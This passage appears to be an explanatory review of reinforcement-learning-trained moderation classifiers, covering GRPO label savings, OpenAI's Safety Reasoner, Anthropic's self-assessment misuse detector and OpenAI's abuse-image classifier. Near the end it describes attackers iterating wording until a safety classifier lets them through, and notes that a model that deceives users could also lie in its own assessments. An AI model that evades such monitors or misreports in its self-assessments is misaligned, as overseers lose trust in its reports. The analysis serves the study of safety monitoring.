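The same team found that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more consistent. On Task 2, GRPO raised the accuracy of single answers from the SFT model's 72 per cent to 82 per cent. A majority vote over 32 answers from the SFT model reached 77 per cent, half of that improvement, but used 32 times the compute per post. After GRPO, voting added only one percentage point.

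Liu and colleagues suggest using the chance that at least one of N answers is right to estimate how much GRPO could improve a model. With two labels this estimate is of very little use, because it would predict enormous gains even for a model that guesses at random.

### The claim of a hundredfold saving in labels

The paper claims, based on 61 examples from Task 1, that reinforcement learning needs up to 100 times fewer labels than SFT. Before training, the team had Qwen 3 8B answer each of 677 training examples six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement otherwise. They then trained on different subsets.

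| Training examples | Number | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Easy | 566 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples add up to 703, but the total should be 677. Removing the 76 hard examples from 677 does leave 601, and 61 of those are disagreement examples, so the true number of easy examples may be 540. Liu and colleagues also write that removing hard examples consistently improves performance, but in their results both scores fell by 0.01 when they removed only hard examples.

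The finding about the disagreements is more convincing, because GRPO gets most of its signal about the label from posts on which the model's answers differ. The run trained on the 61 disagreements matched the full-set run on F1, and their intervals were nearly identical.

The factor of 100 comes from multiplying two results. An earlier experiment suggested that reinforcement learning needs about a tenth as many labels as SFT, and filtering reduced the number of examples by a further factor of 11. But the earlier experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the filtering used Qwen 3 8B. The estimate also depends on the SFT labels being as good as the others, which is uncertain. SFT might also need fewer examples if reviewers labelled the posts on which the model is least certain.

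The team picked the 61 examples from a set of 677 that were already labelled. Labels are needed to tell easy examples from hard ones, but not to find examples where sampled answers disagree. A platform could therefore sample six answers for each unlabelled post and send its experts only the posts whose answers disagree. For 677 posts, this would take 4,062 short generations and about 61 expert labels. The method could reduce expert labelling, but the evidence comes from one run on one task.

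The F1 scores of up to 0.88 are much higher than the 0.49 to 0.61 for the same model and task in the test of rewards. The two experiments must have used different test data, settings or weights. Perhaps only some scores are weighted to reflect how rare violations are on the platform, since the team labels its batch-size results "unweighted". Rarer violations mean more false alarms for each correct flag, which lowers precision and F1. Either way, numbers from different experiments in the paper are not comparable, and the high F1 gives little indication of how well the classifier would do in production.

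### A policy in the prompt

According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work on moderation with language models relied mainly on prompting or SFT. This work includes guard models such as Llama Guard and BingoGuard, which screen a chatbot's conversations for unsafe content. OpenAI took a different approach with Safety Reasoner, an internal tool it describes in *introducing gpt oss safeguard*, the announcement of a safety classifier with downloadable weights.

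OpenAI began training the tool with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model when its judgment matched that of human experts. The reward is again based on correctness, with no learned reward model. The training was meant to teach the model how a written policy leads to a decision, so that a policy change would not require a new classifier.

The company says it can now update a safety policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with strict policies and a lot of compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. Jungo and Fischer's experiment with new document types supports a similar conclusion.

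This flexibility requires a lot of compute. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of OpenAI's total compute. A conventional classifier needs one forward pass per post, whereas writing a 250-word explanation takes several hundred. For a rule that rarely changes and has plenty of labelled examples, the conventional classifier uses much less compute, and its scores are usually better suited to a strict limit on false alarms.

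### A model that assesses its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper design from Anthropic, in which Claude judges each conversation immediately after it replies. The system appends a short hidden instruction, and Claude writes a compact record of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

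A separate safety model uses most of its compute to process the conversation and the rules. Claude has already processed the conversation, and the results are still in memory (the KV cache), so the assessment only requires processing the new instruction and generating a few output tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the extra compute at under 2 per cent, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate safety models.

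The same article gives an account of the training, which had two stages. In the supervised stage, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Claude learned to reproduce them, with the loss covering only the assessment and not the user's messages or Claude's replies. This masking kept Claude from learning to imitate the harmful requests. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward depended on six things:

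- whether the output had a valid format
- whether it flagged violations correctly
- whether it named the right category of harm
- whether it named the right subcategory
- whether it reported refusals correctly
- how close its priority score was to the stronger model's

The last item gives partial credit, so a near miss on priority earns more than a large error. All six items can be computed by comparing Claude's record with a reference, so this design does not need a reward model trained on preference pairs. 凤凰网 gives no scores for the model after the supervised stage alone, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning added.

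Zhang and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another model rather than with human experts. Misuse that both models miss therefore doesn't lower Claude's score, and a correct flag may count as a false positive if the stronger classifier doesn't flag the same conversation. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

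Recall depends heavily on model size. In a test of four sizes, 凤凰网 reports, recall at 1 per cent false positives was about 16 per cent for the smallest model and 96 per cent for the largest. (That test was presumably different from the one on which Fable 5 scored 78.) Few of the differences between SFT and reinforcement learning on public datasets come near that 80-point gap. Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, and recall on the missing category hardly fell, staying above 80 per cent for fraud. The model probably recognises fraud from its general knowledge, and the training mostly teaches it how to report what it recognises.

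A false-positive rate of 1 per cent is still high for a service with millions of conversations, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. If an ordinary account has 20 conversations a day, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, its chance of getting three or more flags in a day is about 0.1 per cent. An account that misuses the model in all 20 conversations would almost certainly get at least three, even with recall of 78 per cent.

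In practice, false positives are not independent, because a professional security tester might trigger them all day. To deal with this, an administrator can list in the system prompt the targets the tester has permission to attack.

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks as they happened, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79 to 54 per cent. Attackers can learn from each block which wording failed and keep trying until something passes, much as a policy finds text that a reward model overrates. They get no such feedback when the system records its flags silently. In one investigation, the system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

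凤凰网 says that Claude inherits the blind spots of the model that supplied its training examples, and that a model able to deceive users in its replies could also lie in its assessments.

### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

In November 2026 OpenAI released a free classifier that helps vetted organisations find child sexual abuse material, including previously uncatalogued images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that a partnership with NCMEC allowed the company to train and test the classifier on restricted data from past cases. They don't mention reinforcement learning, so the classifier's results are not evidence for or against training classifiers with rewards, but the results do show how a company measures a classifier when false alarms are harmful and very few people are allowed to see the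 data.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates, based on images that users had uploaded. The new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, 250 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 250. Wrongful flags would drop from 750 to 270, cutting the false-positive rate by 64 per cent.

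OpenAI's calculation holds recall roughly constant and compares false alarms, whereas Anthropic holds the false-positive rate constant and compares recall. Both methods avoid judging a classifier by flags or catches alone. But OpenAI's estimate is relative to its older tool, so abusive images that both tools miss don't affect it.

Figures from the early partners are harder to interpret. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is precision at a high threshold. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations. This is recall for one kind of image, and it means little without a false-positive rate.

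OpenAI also published a model card with results for different groups of children. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups in the card. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for revealing the gap, since other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, and they expect the company to investigate the cause. Lowering the threshold for all images would catch more abuse in every group but would also produce more false alarms, and overall recall could improve without the gap narrowing.
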